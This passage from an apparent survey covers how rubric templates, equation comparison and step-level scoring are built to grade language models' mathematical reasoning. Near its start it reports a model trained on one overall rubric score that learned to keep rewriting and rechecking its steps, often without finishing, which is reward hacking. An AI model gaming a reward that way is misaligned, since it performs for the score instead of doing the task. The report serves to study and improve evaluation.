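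A similar problem can arise when rubric scores become a training reward. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined a model trained on a single overall rubric score. In 48.1% of its attempts at the 2025 AIME, the model kept rewriting and rechecking its steps, often without finishing. They think the score rewarded visible checking, so the model learned to produce more of it. Anyone writing rubrics for training should probably be especially wary of items that reward how a solution looks.

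### Order and dependence

Even if the template numbers its items, a solution needs to follow their order only when one item relies on another. In the number puzzle, a solver can present the expression that scores 15 before or after proving that 16 is impossible, so requiring the template's order would penalise a harmless difference.

Authors can instead record which steps depend on which. *DAG-Math* (2025) requires an annotator to list, for each step, the smallest set of earlier steps that it directly needs. Steps that come straight from the problem statement need none. A grader can then accept any order in which each step follows the ones it depends on.

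*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of link between rubric items. If the earlier item fails, the later one can still earn partial credit when the link is a weak prerequisite, but should earn little when it is a strong one. With an activation link, the earlier item determines whether the later one applies. For example, an item about the base case applies only if the solver uses induction. The links must not form a loop, so a program removes the less important ones if they do.

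There is some evidence that judges need this help. Wang, Ma and colleagues took 30 correct solutions and in each one swapped a step with another that depended on it. Most of the models they tested almost never found the swapped pair. The sample is small, and the test is demanding because a model had to name the exact steps. Still, the result suggests that a template's author shouldn't rely on a judge model to notice dependencies that nobody has written down.

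### Naming a method or only a result

An author can describe how to reach a result or only what the result is. Suppose that the problem is to find the minimum of x + 4/x for x > 0. A method-bound template could have three items:

1. Cite the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means: a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for positive a and b.
2. Note that the product of x and 4/x is always 4, so x + 4/x ≥ 2√4 = 4.
3. Give the equality case: x = 4/x, so x = 2.

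A method-neutral template needs only two:

1. Show that 4 is a lower bound, meaning that x + 4/x ≥ 4 for all x > 0.
2. Show that x + 4/x attains the value 4 at x = 2.

The two neutral items follow from the definition of a minimum as a lower bound that the expression attains, so together they suffice. Both are necessary, because 3 is a lower bound that the expression never equals, and 5 is a value it takes at x = 1 but not a lower bound.

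The word "show" matters because the inequality x + 4/x ≥ 4 nearly restates the answer. The template has to require an argument for every positive x, so a table of values would not pass. The second item is much easier, since a solver can meet it by substituting x = 2. If the template assigns points, most of them should go to the lower bound.

The first item of the method-bound template has a different weakness, because a solver can meet it just by naming a theorem. Chen recommends giving no points for this and instead rewarding a solver who applies the theorem to a particular object and draws the right conclusion. An author who follows this advice would merge the first two items into "apply the inequality to x and 4/x and conclude that x + 4/x ≥ 4".

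In the style of MAMath-Bench, the merged item would also include the condition that x and 4/x are positive. The inequality fails without this condition, since the expression equals −4 at x = −2. But this format also includes the rule, which ties each milestone to a method. A skeleton that lists only assertions avoids this, at least in principle.

The method-bound template makes mistakes easier to locate. If a solver chooses the right inequality but miscalculates the product, a grader can see which item failed, whereas the neutral template shows only that the lower bound is missing. But the method-bound template has no item for a solver who writes x + 4/x − 4 = (x − 2)²/x and observes that this is never negative.

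Longer templates can mix the two kinds. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) includes a marking scheme for a 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problem, which is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. The scheme gives 2 points for a particular counting argument and another 2 for proving that a polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients can't have roots that are all real and distinct. It accepts either of two standard proofs of this lemma.

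*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the choice affects grading. One rubric distributed 7 points over the main steps of a reference solution. Another gave points for milestones, which a solver could reach by proving the same intermediate statement or an equivalent one. On olympiad solutions from MathArena, the average difference from expert marks was 1.49 points with the first rubric and 1.26 with the second. On a separate set of 90 solutions, the averages were 1.26 and 1.20. The milestone rubric was closer to the expert marks both times, but the gap between the rubrics on the second set is too small to mean much.

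Mahdavi and colleagues also tried a hybrid that weighted milestones by how hard each step in the reference solution was to think of. It did worse than milestones alone on both sets. They suggest that the two ideas conflict, because a step's difficulty is specific to one approach, while a milestone can be common to several. An author who writes method-neutral items should probably not weight them by the difficulty of one method.

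### How many routes

A neutral template for x + 4/x covers every valid solution, but for harder problems, different approaches may share no intermediate results. Chen therefore recommends a separate rubric for each class of approach. Graders mark the solution under each rubric and usually take the highest score. They never add points from different approaches, because partial progress on two approaches doesn't combine into a proof.

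MAMath-Bench has several milestone sequences for 63 of its 800 problems (about 8%), the ones for which the annotators noticed distinct solutions. The share of problems that have distinct solutions could be much higher, because someone who has just worked through one solution has trouble thinking of others.

Collecting real solutions is a more systematic approach. Mahdavi and colleagues gathered many solutions to each problem from an online olympiad forum and had a model group them by approach. For each new solution, the model picked the most similar group and used a rubric based on that group. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) adopts this method but fixes the groups and rubrics once per problem, so that every judge uses the same ones. This works well for famous contest problems with many published solutions, but a new problem may have only its author's solution.

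Other projects write one template and ask graders to be flexible. The grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes the marking scheme as advisory and does not require proofs to use the same order, lemmas or technique. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of automatic graders on university-level proofs, gave its human experts a similar instruction. This is less work for the template's author, but the grader must judge unfamiliar arguments without much help from the template.

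### Checking the template

A mistake in a template does more damage than a grader's mistake, because it can affect the mark of every solution to that problem. Zheng and colleagues curated their problems in four steps. They wrote problems or adapted puzzles, refined the wording, had people solve the problems again independently, and rewrote items that resembled common exam questions. The independent solving was meant to find ambiguous problems. It checks the problem more than the skeleton, and it evidently did not catch the error in the printed example.

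Wang, Ma and colleagues had eight graduate students in mathematics and computer science review the milestones in pairs, without knowing where the problems came from or what the researchers hoped to find. Two computer science professors then discussed and settled every disputed case. This procedure finds mistakes that at least one reviewer in a pair notices, but it is less likely to find a valid approach that neither thought of.

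Chen's procedure adds a trial on real papers. The captain first tries to solve the problem, then reads the official solutions and, if possible, some by contestants. For each approach, the captain lists the main milestones, weaker versions of them, claims that people might guess without proof, and common errors. Then the captain tries the items on randomly chosen papers and looks for anything missing. Point values come last, after discussion with the other graders. For templates used to grade language models, the equivalent would be a trial on a sample of solutions written by models, including some false positives.

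### What it costs and what models can draft

Few people have measured how long experts need to write a mathematical template of this kind. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that skeletons can require expert effort but do not say how many hours. At USEMO, captains draft their rubrics in the first half of the week after the contest and finish them by Friday, but this is calendar time and includes discussion and trials. Equation templates, which consist of formulas that a program can compare, have separate annotation times.

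The best measurement of writing time comes from medicine. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours on 3,108 accepted rubrics, an average of 17.7 minutes each. At $100 an hour, that is about $29.50 per rubric. At the same speed, 150 problems would take 44 hours and 800 would take 236. Olympiad problems would almost certainly take longer, since the template writer has to understand several solutions, and a second reviewer would add more time.

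Models can write drafts very cheaply. OpenAI's o3 wrote rubrics for about $0.02 each in the clinical project. The share of drafts that are good enough to use matters more than the price. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write marking schemes for contest problems from the reference solutions, using prompts based on Chen's advice. In one round, two experts both rated 35 of 36 schemes at least 2 out of 3, where 2 meant mostly correct with room for improvement. They judged about 85% of the schemes in the final collection to be reasonable and of high quality.

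*MMTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark for mathematics tutoring, found a similar share of problems. Its authors reviewed every rubric drafted by Gemini 2.5 Pro and corrected about 12.8% of them. At that rate, about 100 of 800 templates would need corrections. Both figures come from a 2025 model, and newer models may do better.

Ma and colleagues' experts complained most about model-written schemes that gave credit for merely stating a lemma, definition or formula. The schemes also tended to follow the official solution. For one USEMO problem, the official rubric gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the contestant had proved, while the model's scheme gave it for steps of the official proof. A contestant who proved a weaker bound by another method could earn credit only under the official rubric. Some schemes also deducted points for minor calculation errors, although the prompt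 had told the model not to.

Two drafts by the same model can also differ enough to affect the marks. When Ma and colleagues replaced their schemes with new ones from the same model and prompt, the automatic grader agreed less with the experts. This was partly to be expected, because the experts had used the original schemes, but the drop is still a good reason to settle on one version of each template before grading begins.

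Xie and colleagues tried to make the drafts more sensitive to real errors. For each of 16,000 problems, they had GPT-5 write several solutions, sorted these into correct and flawed ones, and asked the model to turn the differences into rubric items. The items cover standard reasoning, known pitfalls and optional extras such as a second solution. The flawed solutions give the model examples of errors, which a reference solution alone does not provide.

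Xie and colleagues sorted the solutions only by final answer, which is a weakness. Solutions that reached the correct answer through wrong steps went into the "correct" group, and the model could have turned those steps into items that earn credit. In their check of a smaller model, 194 of 388 solutions with correct answers contained at least one wrong step. GPT-5 probably makes fewer such errors, but a person or a judge model should check the reasoning in the "correct" solutions before anyone derives a template from them.

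## Exact comparison with equation templates and programs

When the reasoning in a solution amounts to a system of equations or a short calculation, a program can compare the solution with its template without a judge model. Upadhyay and Chang (2016) proposed this in *Annotating Derivations* for programs that solved algebra word problems by turning the text into equations.

### Equations and the source of their numbers

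In one of their problems, Alice's and Bob's speeds are in the ratio 5:15. They start 100 miles apart, run towards each other and meet after five hours. The correct equations are

5m = 15n, 5m + 5n = 100

and the speeds are m = 15 and n = 5. But the following equations have the same solution:

m + 5 = n + 15, m + n = 15 + 5

Final-answer matching accepts these even though they make no sense as a description of the problem, since they add parts of a ratio to speeds and ignore the distance and the time.

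Comparing equations directly would catch this mistake but would miss cases where a solver takes the right number from the wrong place. The text about Alice and Bob contains two fives, one in the ratio and one in the time. Upadhyay and Chang therefore record a derivation, which consists of a template and an alignment. The template here is Am = Bn, Cm + Cn = D, with a slot for each number. The alignment maps A to the 5 in the ratio, B to 15, C to "five hours" and D to 100.

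Another of their examples shows why the alignment is necessary. The sum of 2 numbers is 25, and 12 less than 4 times one of the numbers is 16 more than twice the other. The correct equations are m + n = 25 and 4m − 2n = 16 + 12. For the second equation, their solver produced 2m − n = 2 + 12, taking a 2 from "2 numbers", a 1 from "one of the numbers" and another 2 from "twice". This happens to be half of the correct equation, so even an algebraic check would accept it, although the solver never used the 4 or the 16. If the problem had 22 in place of 16, the correct answer would be 14 and 11, but the solver's equations would still give 13 and 12.

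### The equivalence algorithm

Two correct derivations can use different templates, so a grader needs a test of whether they are equivalent. Upadhyay and Chang's algorithm works as follows:

1. Count the slots in each template. If the counts differ, the derivations are not equivalent. The wrong equations for Alice and Bob fail here, because their template, m + A = n + B, m + n = B + A, has two slots instead of four.
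2. List every way of pairing the slots of one template with those of the other. Four slots give 24 pairings.
3. For each pairing, put the same random numbers into paired slots and solve both systems. Discard the pairing as soon as the solutions differ, and keep it if they agree ten times.
4. If at least one pairing remains, the templates are equivalent.
5. Compare the alignments. Under one of the remaining pairings, each pair of slots must take its value from the same number in the text.

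Suppose a second solver writes m + n = P/Q and Rm = Sn. The algorithm tries pairing D with P, C with Q, A with R and B with S. If the random numbers are A = 2, B = 3, C = 1 and D = 10, both systems give m = 6 and n = 4. Pairing C with P and D with Q fails immediately, because the second system then has m + n = 1/10. Last, the algorithm checks that the solver took P from "100", Q from "five hours", and so on.

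The number of pairings grows quickly, from 24 for four slots to 40,320 for eight, but school word problems rarely contain that many numbers.

### Why random numbers work and where the test can fail

Solving the correct template symbolically gives m = BD/(C(A + B)) and n = AD/(C(A + B)). The solution of any such linear system is also a ratio of polynomials in the slot values. Two different ratios can agree only where a certain nonzero polynomial equals zero. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, random values from a large set rarely make that polynomial zero.

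For example, the wrong equations for Alice and Bob always give m = B and n = A. A template with four slots that did the same would agree with the correct one only when D = C(A + B), as in the original problem, where 100 = 5(5 + 15). If the algorithm draws whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, at most one value of D satisfies this for any choice of A, B and C. The wrong template therefore passes a single test with probability at most 1 in 1,000, and passes ten tests with probability at most 1 in 10³⁰. Upadhyay and Chang checked the algorithm's matches by hand and found no false ones.

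The algorithm is more likely to reject a valid derivation. A solver might give the two runners separate slots, writing Cm + En = D and taking both C and E from "five hours". The reasoning is the same, but the template fails the first step because it has five slots. A solver might also choose a different unknown, such as k, where the speeds are 5k and 15k. The equation is then 5(5k + 15k) = 100, which gives k = 1. The algorithm rejects this sound derivation because 1 does not match 15 and 5.

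### Results on three datasets

To test the measure, Upadhyay and Chang trained the same solver in two ways. They trained one version on problems and their equations, which meant inferring which number in the text each coefficient came from, and the other on annotated derivations. They then scored both versions by solution accuracy (the final numbers), derivation accuracy (the algorithm above) and equation accuracy, an approximation that earlier researchers had used.

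| Dataset | Trained on | Solution accuracy | Equation accuracy | Derivation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALG-514 | Equations | 76.2% | 72.7% | 75.5% |
| ALG-514 | Derivations | 78.4% | 73.9% | 77.8% |
| DRAW-1K | Equations | 52.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| DRAW-1K | Derivations | 55.0% | 48.0% | 53.0% |
| Dolphin-L | Equations | 55.1% | 50.1% | 44.2% |
| Dolphin-L | Derivations | 57.5% | 36.8% | 54.9% |

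A correct derivation always leads to the correct solution, so the gap between solution and derivation accuracy comes from correct answers whose derivations don't match the reference. On Dolphin-L, a set of number puzzles, these make up 20% of the first solver's correct answers and 5% of the second's. On ALG-514, they make up about 1% for both solvers. Dolphin-L is more prone to such errors because in over 35% of its problems, a number in the equations could come from more than one place in the text.

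Equation accuracy has a serious flaw: it can mark a correct alignment wrong. There is no annotated alignment to compare with, so the reference is chosen at random from all the derivations that produce the right equations. In one ALG-514 problem, Mrs. Martin buys 3 cups of coffee and 2 bagels, and Mr. Martin buys 2 cups of coffee and 5 bagels. The reference used the 2 from Mrs. Martin's bagels as the number of Mr. Martin's coffees, so a solver that aligned the numbers properly would be marked wrong. On Dolphin-L, equation accuracy fell by 13.3 points when the solver learned from derivations, although the other two measures rose.

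The 10.7-point rise in derivation accuracy on Dolphin-L is not independent proof that the measure is better, because the second solver was trained on the same kind of annotation that the measure rewards. The second solver also had higher solution accuracy on every dataset, but by only 2.2 to 3.0 points, and 3 points is six of the 200 test problems in DRAW-1K. The individual errors are stronger evidence, because anyone can check that "2 numbers" is the wrong source for a coefficient.

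These templates take little manual work to produce. A program builds each one from the equations, and a person steps in only to choose the source of a number when several are possible. Upadhyay and Chang annotated over 2,300 problems this way and then verified the results. They also used the equivalence algorithm to merge duplicate templates, which would otherwise have inflated the number of distinct templates by more than 30%.

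### Optimisation models

Language models now also write optimisation models, which specify a quantity to maximise or minimise and the constraints. Researchers often grade these by comparing the optimal value with a stored one, so a wrong model can pass, as it can with final-answer matching. *SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) gives the example of a workshop with 100 machine hours. Each desk takes an hour and earns $50, each bookshelf takes an hour and earns $30, and the workshop can sell at most 70 bookshelves. The best plan is to make 100 desks for $5,000, and a model that omits the limit on bookshelves gives the same plan. But if bookshelves earned $60, the correct model would give 30 desks and 70 bookshelves for $5,700, while the faulty one would give 100 bookshelves for $6,000.

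Comparing optimal values can also reject a correct model. If costs are in dollars in one model and in cents in another, the optimal values differ by a factor of 100 even though the optimal decisions are the same.

*ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the structure of the models. It turns each model into a graph that links its variables to its constraints, fills in random parameters and tests whether the two graphs are the same apart from the names and order of their parts. This strict test rejects a model with slack variables, a standard device for turning inequalities into equations, even when the optimal solution doesn't change.

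Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's method accepts such rewritings and uses proof instead of random tests. A language model proposes which variables correspond, and a solver program searches for a plan that only one of the two models being compared allows, or for two plans that they rank differently. If the solver proves that neither exists, the two models have the same best plans. For nonlinear problems, this guarantee holds up to a small numerical tolerance. The method classified 149 of 150 nonlinear pairs correctly, and the one error occurred because the language model proposed an incomplete correspondence.

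### Running the problem again with new numbers

Changing the numbers in a problem can expose a bad method without anyone reading the solution. If Alice and Bob start 200 miles apart, the correct speeds are 30 and 10, but the wrong equations still give 15 and 5.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *ReasonAgain*, automated this for GSM8K and MATH. They had GPT-4o replace the numbers in each question with named parameters and write a Python function that computes the answer from them. They kept a question only if its function returned the stored answer for the original numbers, which left 1,121 of 2,000 GSM8K questions and 268 of 1,000 MATH questions. GPT-4o then proposed new values and rewrote the questions, and the functions computed the new answers.

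When it wrote out its reasoning, GPT-4o's own accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original GSM8K questions to 75.7% on the new versions, and from 84.3% to 50.8% on MATH. Of the questions it answered correctly in their original form, it solved every new version for only 58.8% on GSM8K and 34.3% on MATH.

Faulty test questions probably explain part of the drop. Three experts checked 100 cases from each dataset and found errors in 8 from GSM8K and 17 from MATH. Some used a negative value for a quantity that has to be positive, and others had a program with the wrong reasoning. If every new version of these cases had a wrong stored answer, that could account for roughly 8 of the 18 points lost on GSM8K and 17 of the 34 lost on MATH. The filter can't reliably exclude programs with wrong reasoning because it is also a form of final-answer matching, and such a program can still produce the right final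 answer.

The failures also cluster in certain problems. GPT-4o solved 79.5% of the new versions of GSM8K questions that it had first answered correctly. If its errors were independent, it would have solved all five versions of a question about 32% of the time, much less than the observed 58.8%. Failures would cluster if the model misunderstood some problems, but also if some programs were wrong.

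Changing the numbers exposes a faulty method only if that method gives a wrong answer on the new ones. In the reflection problem discussed earlier, the model's faulty method gives the right answer for any even number of rounds, so only an odd number would expose it. Even with well-chosen numbers, the test measures how consistently a model solves a type of problem, not whether a particular written solution is sound, and a slip in harder arithmetic lowers the score as much as a wrong method does.

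### Templates that compute every step

A program can also record its intermediate results so that a grader can compare them with the steps of a solution. *A Psychometric and Practical Comparison of Standard Moodle-Based and STACK-Based Step-by-Step Tests* (2026) describes a similar method used in university calculus tests, where a computer algebra system checks the intermediate expressions that students enter.

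*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) applied this to language models with 290 programs for financial calculations, five for each of 58 topics. Each program draws random values, writes a question and computes a reference solution step by step. For $2,000 invested for one year at 4%, compounded quarterly, the steps would compute the final value, 2,000 × 1.01⁴ = $2,081.21, and then the interest, $81.21. Experts found and corrected mistakes in 29 of the programs, including five that used the wrong formula.

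Their metric, ChainEval, gives each pair of reference and solution steps a score:

step score = text similarity × result match

A language-encoding model rates the text similarity from 0 to 1. The result match is 1 if the two results differ by at most 5%, and 0 otherwise. The dynamic time warping algorithm then finds the best alignment of the two sequences, keeping the steps in order but allowing for steps that a solver splits or merges. The alignment counts for 90% of the final score and the final answer for 10%.

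GPT-5 scored 66.6 out of 100 on ChainEval and got 82.0% of the final answers right. GPT-4.1 got more answers right (84.7%) but scored slightly lower on ChainEval (65.3). Eleven of the thirteen leading proprietary models scored between 65 and 67.2, so the metric hardly separates them. Differences in wording probably account for part of the gap to 100. If every result in a solution is correct but the text similarity is 0.7 at each step, the score is 0.9 × 70 + 10 = 73.

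The 5% tolerance can also hide a wrong formula. A solver who used simple interest in the example above would get $80, which is within 1.5% of the correct $81.21, so both steps would match. At 8% over three years, the error would be about 10%, which exceeds the tolerance. Xie, Orel and colleagues took the tolerance from auditing practice, where smaller deviations generally don't matter, but a deviation that small can still come from a conceptual mistake. With a much smaller tolerance, rounding alone could cause a mismatch. One of their programs rounds the interest rate per period to four decimal places, which can change the interest by about 2%.

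On 100 solutions, ChainEval had a rank correlation of 0.655 with experts' marks for reasoning, compared with 0.434 for a common measure of word overlap. ChainEval's figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers used expert marks to set the weight of the final answer. The experts' marks for reasoning and for the final answer had a correlation above 0.94, so the sample can't have contained many clear false positives and provides little evidence of whether ChainEval would detect them.

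*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) relies less on wording. It contains 150 templates for engineering problems, with 15 generated versions of each. A solution reaches a milestone if it states a value within 0.5% of the reference, even in another unit. A separate check recalculates the arithmetic shown in the solution. A judge model is used only for the 11% to 24% of milestones that the program can't find, and it receives the correct values, so it doesn't have to solve the problem.

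In tests of eleven models, including several from 2026, the top five got about 97% to 99% of the final answers right. Running many versions of each problem still revealed differences. GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same accuracy, 97.2% and 96.9%, but GLM solved all 15 versions for 85.3% of the templates, compared with 72.0% for GPT-5.4 mini.

The arithmetic check flagged at least one calculation in 23.2% of the correct answers from Qwen3-235B, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Qwen showed about three times as many calculations per solution, so it had more chances to make a mistake. An expert confirmed 171 of 189 flags.

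But the check does not detect wrong principles. For example, a solution could state that force is mass divided by acceleration but then multiply the two, and every number would match the template. Gull and colleagues planted a misstated rule in 60 solutions with correct answers, and none of the checks that didn't use a judge model flagged any of them. Judge models labelled at most about a third of the planted rules as errors.

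### Problems that are not calculations

All of these methods need a problem whose reasoning fits into a formula or program. Yu and colleagues' procedure lost nearly half of the GSM8K questions and almost three quarters of the MATH questions, and it works poorly for geometry. Even a correct program may contain little of the reasoning that a grader wants to check. For example, a program could test every number up to 9! to find and add the divisors that end in 1. It would return the right sum and work for other factorials, but it would provide no milestones about prime factors.

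Proofs are even harder to check automatically. For the minimum of x + 4/x over positive x, a program can confirm that the value at x = 2 is 4, but it can't prove the lower bound by calculating more values. Formal proof languages can express a claim about every positive x, but they require the whole argument in a form that a computer can check.

Exact comparison also depends on the form of the solution. Upadhyay and Chang's solver produced equations with labelled sources, which were all the algorithm needed, but language models usually write prose. Xie, Orel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to extract final answers and to divide solutions into steps when the text had no clear step labels. An error at this stage can change the score even if the comparison that follows is exact.

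## Matching a written solution to the template and scoring it

A grader usually splits a prose solution into steps, has a judge model decide which steps or template items hold, and combines the verdicts into a process score. Every stage can change the score. Even with the same verdicts, two scoring rules can rank a pair of solutions differently.

### Splitting the text into steps

Here is a short solution to the earlier problem of minimising x + 4/x for positive x:

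> Subtracting 4 and factorising gives x + 4/x − 4 = (x − 2)²/x. The right side is never negative, so x + 4/x ≥ 4. At x = 2 the expression equals 4, so the minimum is 4.

Most researchers split a solution at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). That produces four steps here, and the first is a fragment that can't be judged valid or invalid. *Reasoning Jury* splits at a blank line only if the text before it ends in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. This rule joins the fragment to its equation and produces three steps.

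There is little direct evidence for any of these rules. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends using blank lines mainly as common practice, and notes that paragraph breaks often coincided with natural subgoals in one large annotation project. Models also lay out their work differently, which Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, attribute to their training data. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) merges small pieces into larger steps using words that often open a new step, such as "therefore". But "therefore" is more common in DeepSeek and Qwen3 solutions than in those of GPT-OSS, so a word list that suits one model may produce coarser steps for another.

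A language model could instead split the text by meaning. *Reasoning Jury* rejects this option because the splits change from run to run and the model sometimes alters the text.

Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by having the solver number its own steps. They prompt it to write a free monologue, then a formal solution with steps labeled S1, S2 and so on, then the answer. This makes the step boundaries clear and keeps most false starts in the monologue. But the solver now sets the number of steps, which affects its score.

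### Judging steps or judging items

A judge can look for each template item in the solution. In the prompt that Xie and colleagues use, the judge receives the problem, the rubric, the solution and its final answer. For every rubric item, it returns true or false and the number of the step most closely associated with the item, or −1 if there is none. This method catches omissions, and the step numbers make the verdicts easy to check, but it can miss a false statement that no rubric item covers.

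The judge can also assess each written step of the solution. Zheng and colleagues' judge, Gemini-3-Pro, compares each step with the skeleton and scores it 1 or 0. A step can use different words but must assert the required claim. This catches wrong steps, but an omitted assertion gets no score because there is no step to assess.

Some graders allow more than two verdicts. *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad physics problems, gives half a mark to a step that has the right idea but contains a local error or lacks a condition. Gull and colleagues let their judge rule that a milestone was reached, missing, or not needed for the route the solution took. They give credit only for milestones reached, because the judge also ruled "not needed" for values that the solution had wrongly left out.

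### Combining the verdicts

Suppose a template has five assertions and three solvers attempt the problem. The first solver writes six steps. Step 1 is wrong and fails to establish the first assertion, but the other five steps are valid and cover the remaining four assertions. The second solver covers all five assertions in ten valid steps. The third covers two assertions in two valid steps, then gives an answer.

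The simplest scores are the share of assertions the solution covers and the share of its steps that are valid. *MME-CoT* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about images, calls these recall and precision and combines them into F1, their harmonic mean. Xia and colleagues' rule, described earlier, scores the whole solution by the validity of its worst step.

| Solution | Assertions covered | Steps valid | F1 | Worst step |
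|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps, first one wrong | 80% | 83% | 82% | 0 |
| Ten flawless steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Two flawless steps | 40% | 100% | 57% | 1 |

Coverage and F1 rank the six-step solution well above the two-step one, while the other two rules reverse the order. Both orders are valid because the rules serve different purposes. Coverage suits a teacher who wants to know how much of the problem a student solved, and the score of the worst step suits an engineer who wants to filter out every solution with an error.

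Not all papers define precision the same way. *MME-CoT* counts every correct step, but *THINK-Bench* (2025) counts only steps that match the reference, so a valid step from another method lowers the score.

Milestone coverage is also a poor measure of whether a solution is sound. In Gull and colleagues' engineering benchmark, the four weakest models' incorrect solutions contained 46% to 59% of the milestones, while coincidental matches would account for at most 17.5%. Most of these solutions probably followed a correct approach until they made a calculation error. But a solution can contain every milestone and still have a false step between them.

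The share of valid steps is easy to inflate. If the six-step solver adds four true but useless remarks, the share rises from 83% to 90%. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) points out that models trained to find errors in steps often give good scores to valid but unnecessary steps. Xia and colleagues therefore rate redundancy separately and score the whole solution by its most redundant step, so a solution with one useless remark can score as badly as one with ten.

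Other rules give the final answer so much weight that they can't detect false positives. *HiPhO* (Yu, Wan et al., 2025), a collection of physics olympiad exams, scores each problem by its answer and by its steps and keeps the higher score. This follows the custom of physics examiners, who give full marks for a correct answer and award partial credit for the steps when the answer is wrong.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM-Physics*, reach a similar result by another path. Their template is a graph that shows which formulas depend on which. If a solution contains a formula from the graph, it earns credit for that formula and for all of its prerequisites:

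score = (matched formulas and all their prerequisites) / (all formulas in the template)

This rule is fair to a solver who does routine steps mentally. But every formula in the graph leads to a final answer, so a solution that states only the correct final answers scores 100%. The rule is justified only if nobody can get a result without its prerequisites, which isn't true for false positives.

Changing only the item weights seems to matter much less. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the rubric items and the judge's verdicts fixed and compared several ways of weighting them. None was consistently better, and one gain was just 0.27 percentage points. The rules in the table differ more because they count different things.

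### Credit for work after a slip

A solver who makes an early mistake may carry the wrong value through later steps that are otherwise correct. School examiners call credit for such work "follow-through" or "error carried forward", and they have detailed rules for it.

SQA's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024), from Scotland's examination authority, tells markers to mark all the work after an error. They never deduct marks, so a candidate loses only the marks that the mistake prevents them from earning. To earn follow-through marks, the later work must be about as difficult as the original, since some mistakes make a problem easier. In a "show that" question, the last mark is normally not available as follow-through. That makes sense, because a candidate who knows the required result can adjust their work to reach it.

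*Notes and guidance* (2024), from the English exam board AQA, shows that the template can specify follow-through for each mark separately. In one three-mark question, students write down a matrix and multiply it by another. A student who gets the first matrix wrong but multiplies it correctly earns two marks, because the scheme labels the last mark as follow-through. In another three-mark question, a student writes an equation with only one side correct, then solves it without further error. The student earns one mark for the correct side but none for the answer, because the scheme doesn't label the answer mark as follow-through.

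Without such labels, graders have to make decisions that a template could have settled in advance. In one case from *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), a student substituted a wrong value. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated it as a minor numerical error and gave 4 out of 5, including credit for the later work. The human marker gave 1 out of 5, because the substitution invalidated both the field strength and the acceleration calculated from it.

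A judge model can also be too generous because it can finish the solution itself. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on students' work, has the judge continue an unclear solution in the student's direction to understand what the student meant. The prompt also includes two warnings against giving full credit just because this continuation solves the problem.

The opposite mistake is to count one error twice. Ma and colleagues found that a single conceptual error could stop their grader from awarding several checkpoints and also trigger a deduction for a "major error". Some solutions with substantial progress scored 0 out of 7 as a result. Mahdavi and colleagues have their judge trace where the solution reuses each error before awarding partial credit, which should help separate the steps that depend on an error from those that don't. Dekoninck and colleagues ask the model drafting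 a marking scheme to make its checkpoints logically independent, which limits double counting from the start.

Graders need a separate rule for errors that a solver notices and repairs, especially when grading models that reason at length. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that existing step scores penalise a wrong step even if the next one corrects it. Ma and colleagues' grader penalised DeepSeek-R1 in this way when the model began an olympiad problem with incorrect equations, then started again and found a valid solution. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on physics research, has a sensible rule: an error that the solver explicitly corrects doesn't invalidate a complete answer, but an unresolved contradiction in a required argument does.

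### The ReasoningMath-Plus score

Zheng and colleagues' score for ReasoningMath-Plus starts from the share of valid steps and subtracts penalties for an unexpected length and for an early error. If a solution has N steps and the reference has L, the formulas are:

base score = 10 × (number of valid steps) / N

length penalty = 4ηr·eʳ, up to a maximum of 3, where r = |N − L|/L

first-error penalty = 5 × (1 − H(t − 1)/H_max), where t is the number of the first wrong step

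process score = base score − length penalty − first-error penalty, or 0 if this is negative

The factor η is 1.5 if the solution is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise. Zheng and colleagues derived H from the errors of the tested models. For each step number, they estimated how likely a solution with no earlier error is to go wrong at that step. H(t) is the sum of these estimates up to step t, and H_max is its maximum. Since H(0) = 0, a solution with an error in the first step loses the full 5 points. The penalty then shrinks with each step and disappears after step 25. The penalty is also capped at 5, but the formula never exceeds that.

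They chose the constants by trying many combinations and keeping those that agreed best with human preferences. They also report an overall score that weights the process score at 70% and the final answer at 30%, where a correct answer gets 10 points and a wrong one gets 0.

For the three solutions above, the process scores are:

| Solution | Base score | Length penalty | First-error penalty | Process score |
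|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps, first one wrong | 8.33 | 0.98 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Ten flawless steps | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Two flawless steps | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7.0 |

The six-step solution loses 1.67 points from its base score and another 5 as a penalty for the same error. Zheng and colleagues justify the large penalty by arguing that early mistakes often spread and dominate later reasoning. But when an error spreads, the later steps are invalid too, so the base score is already low. If all six steps were wrong, the score would be 0 with or without the penalty. The penalty makes the most difference when the later steps remain valid, which is when its justification is weakest.

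The ten-step solution's only flaw is its length. With a five-step reference, the length penalty is 0.98 for six steps, 2.39 for seven, and the maximum of 3 for eight or more. Zheng and colleagues intend their skeletons to allow longer solutions, but a solution can score 10 points only if it has exactly as many steps as the reference.

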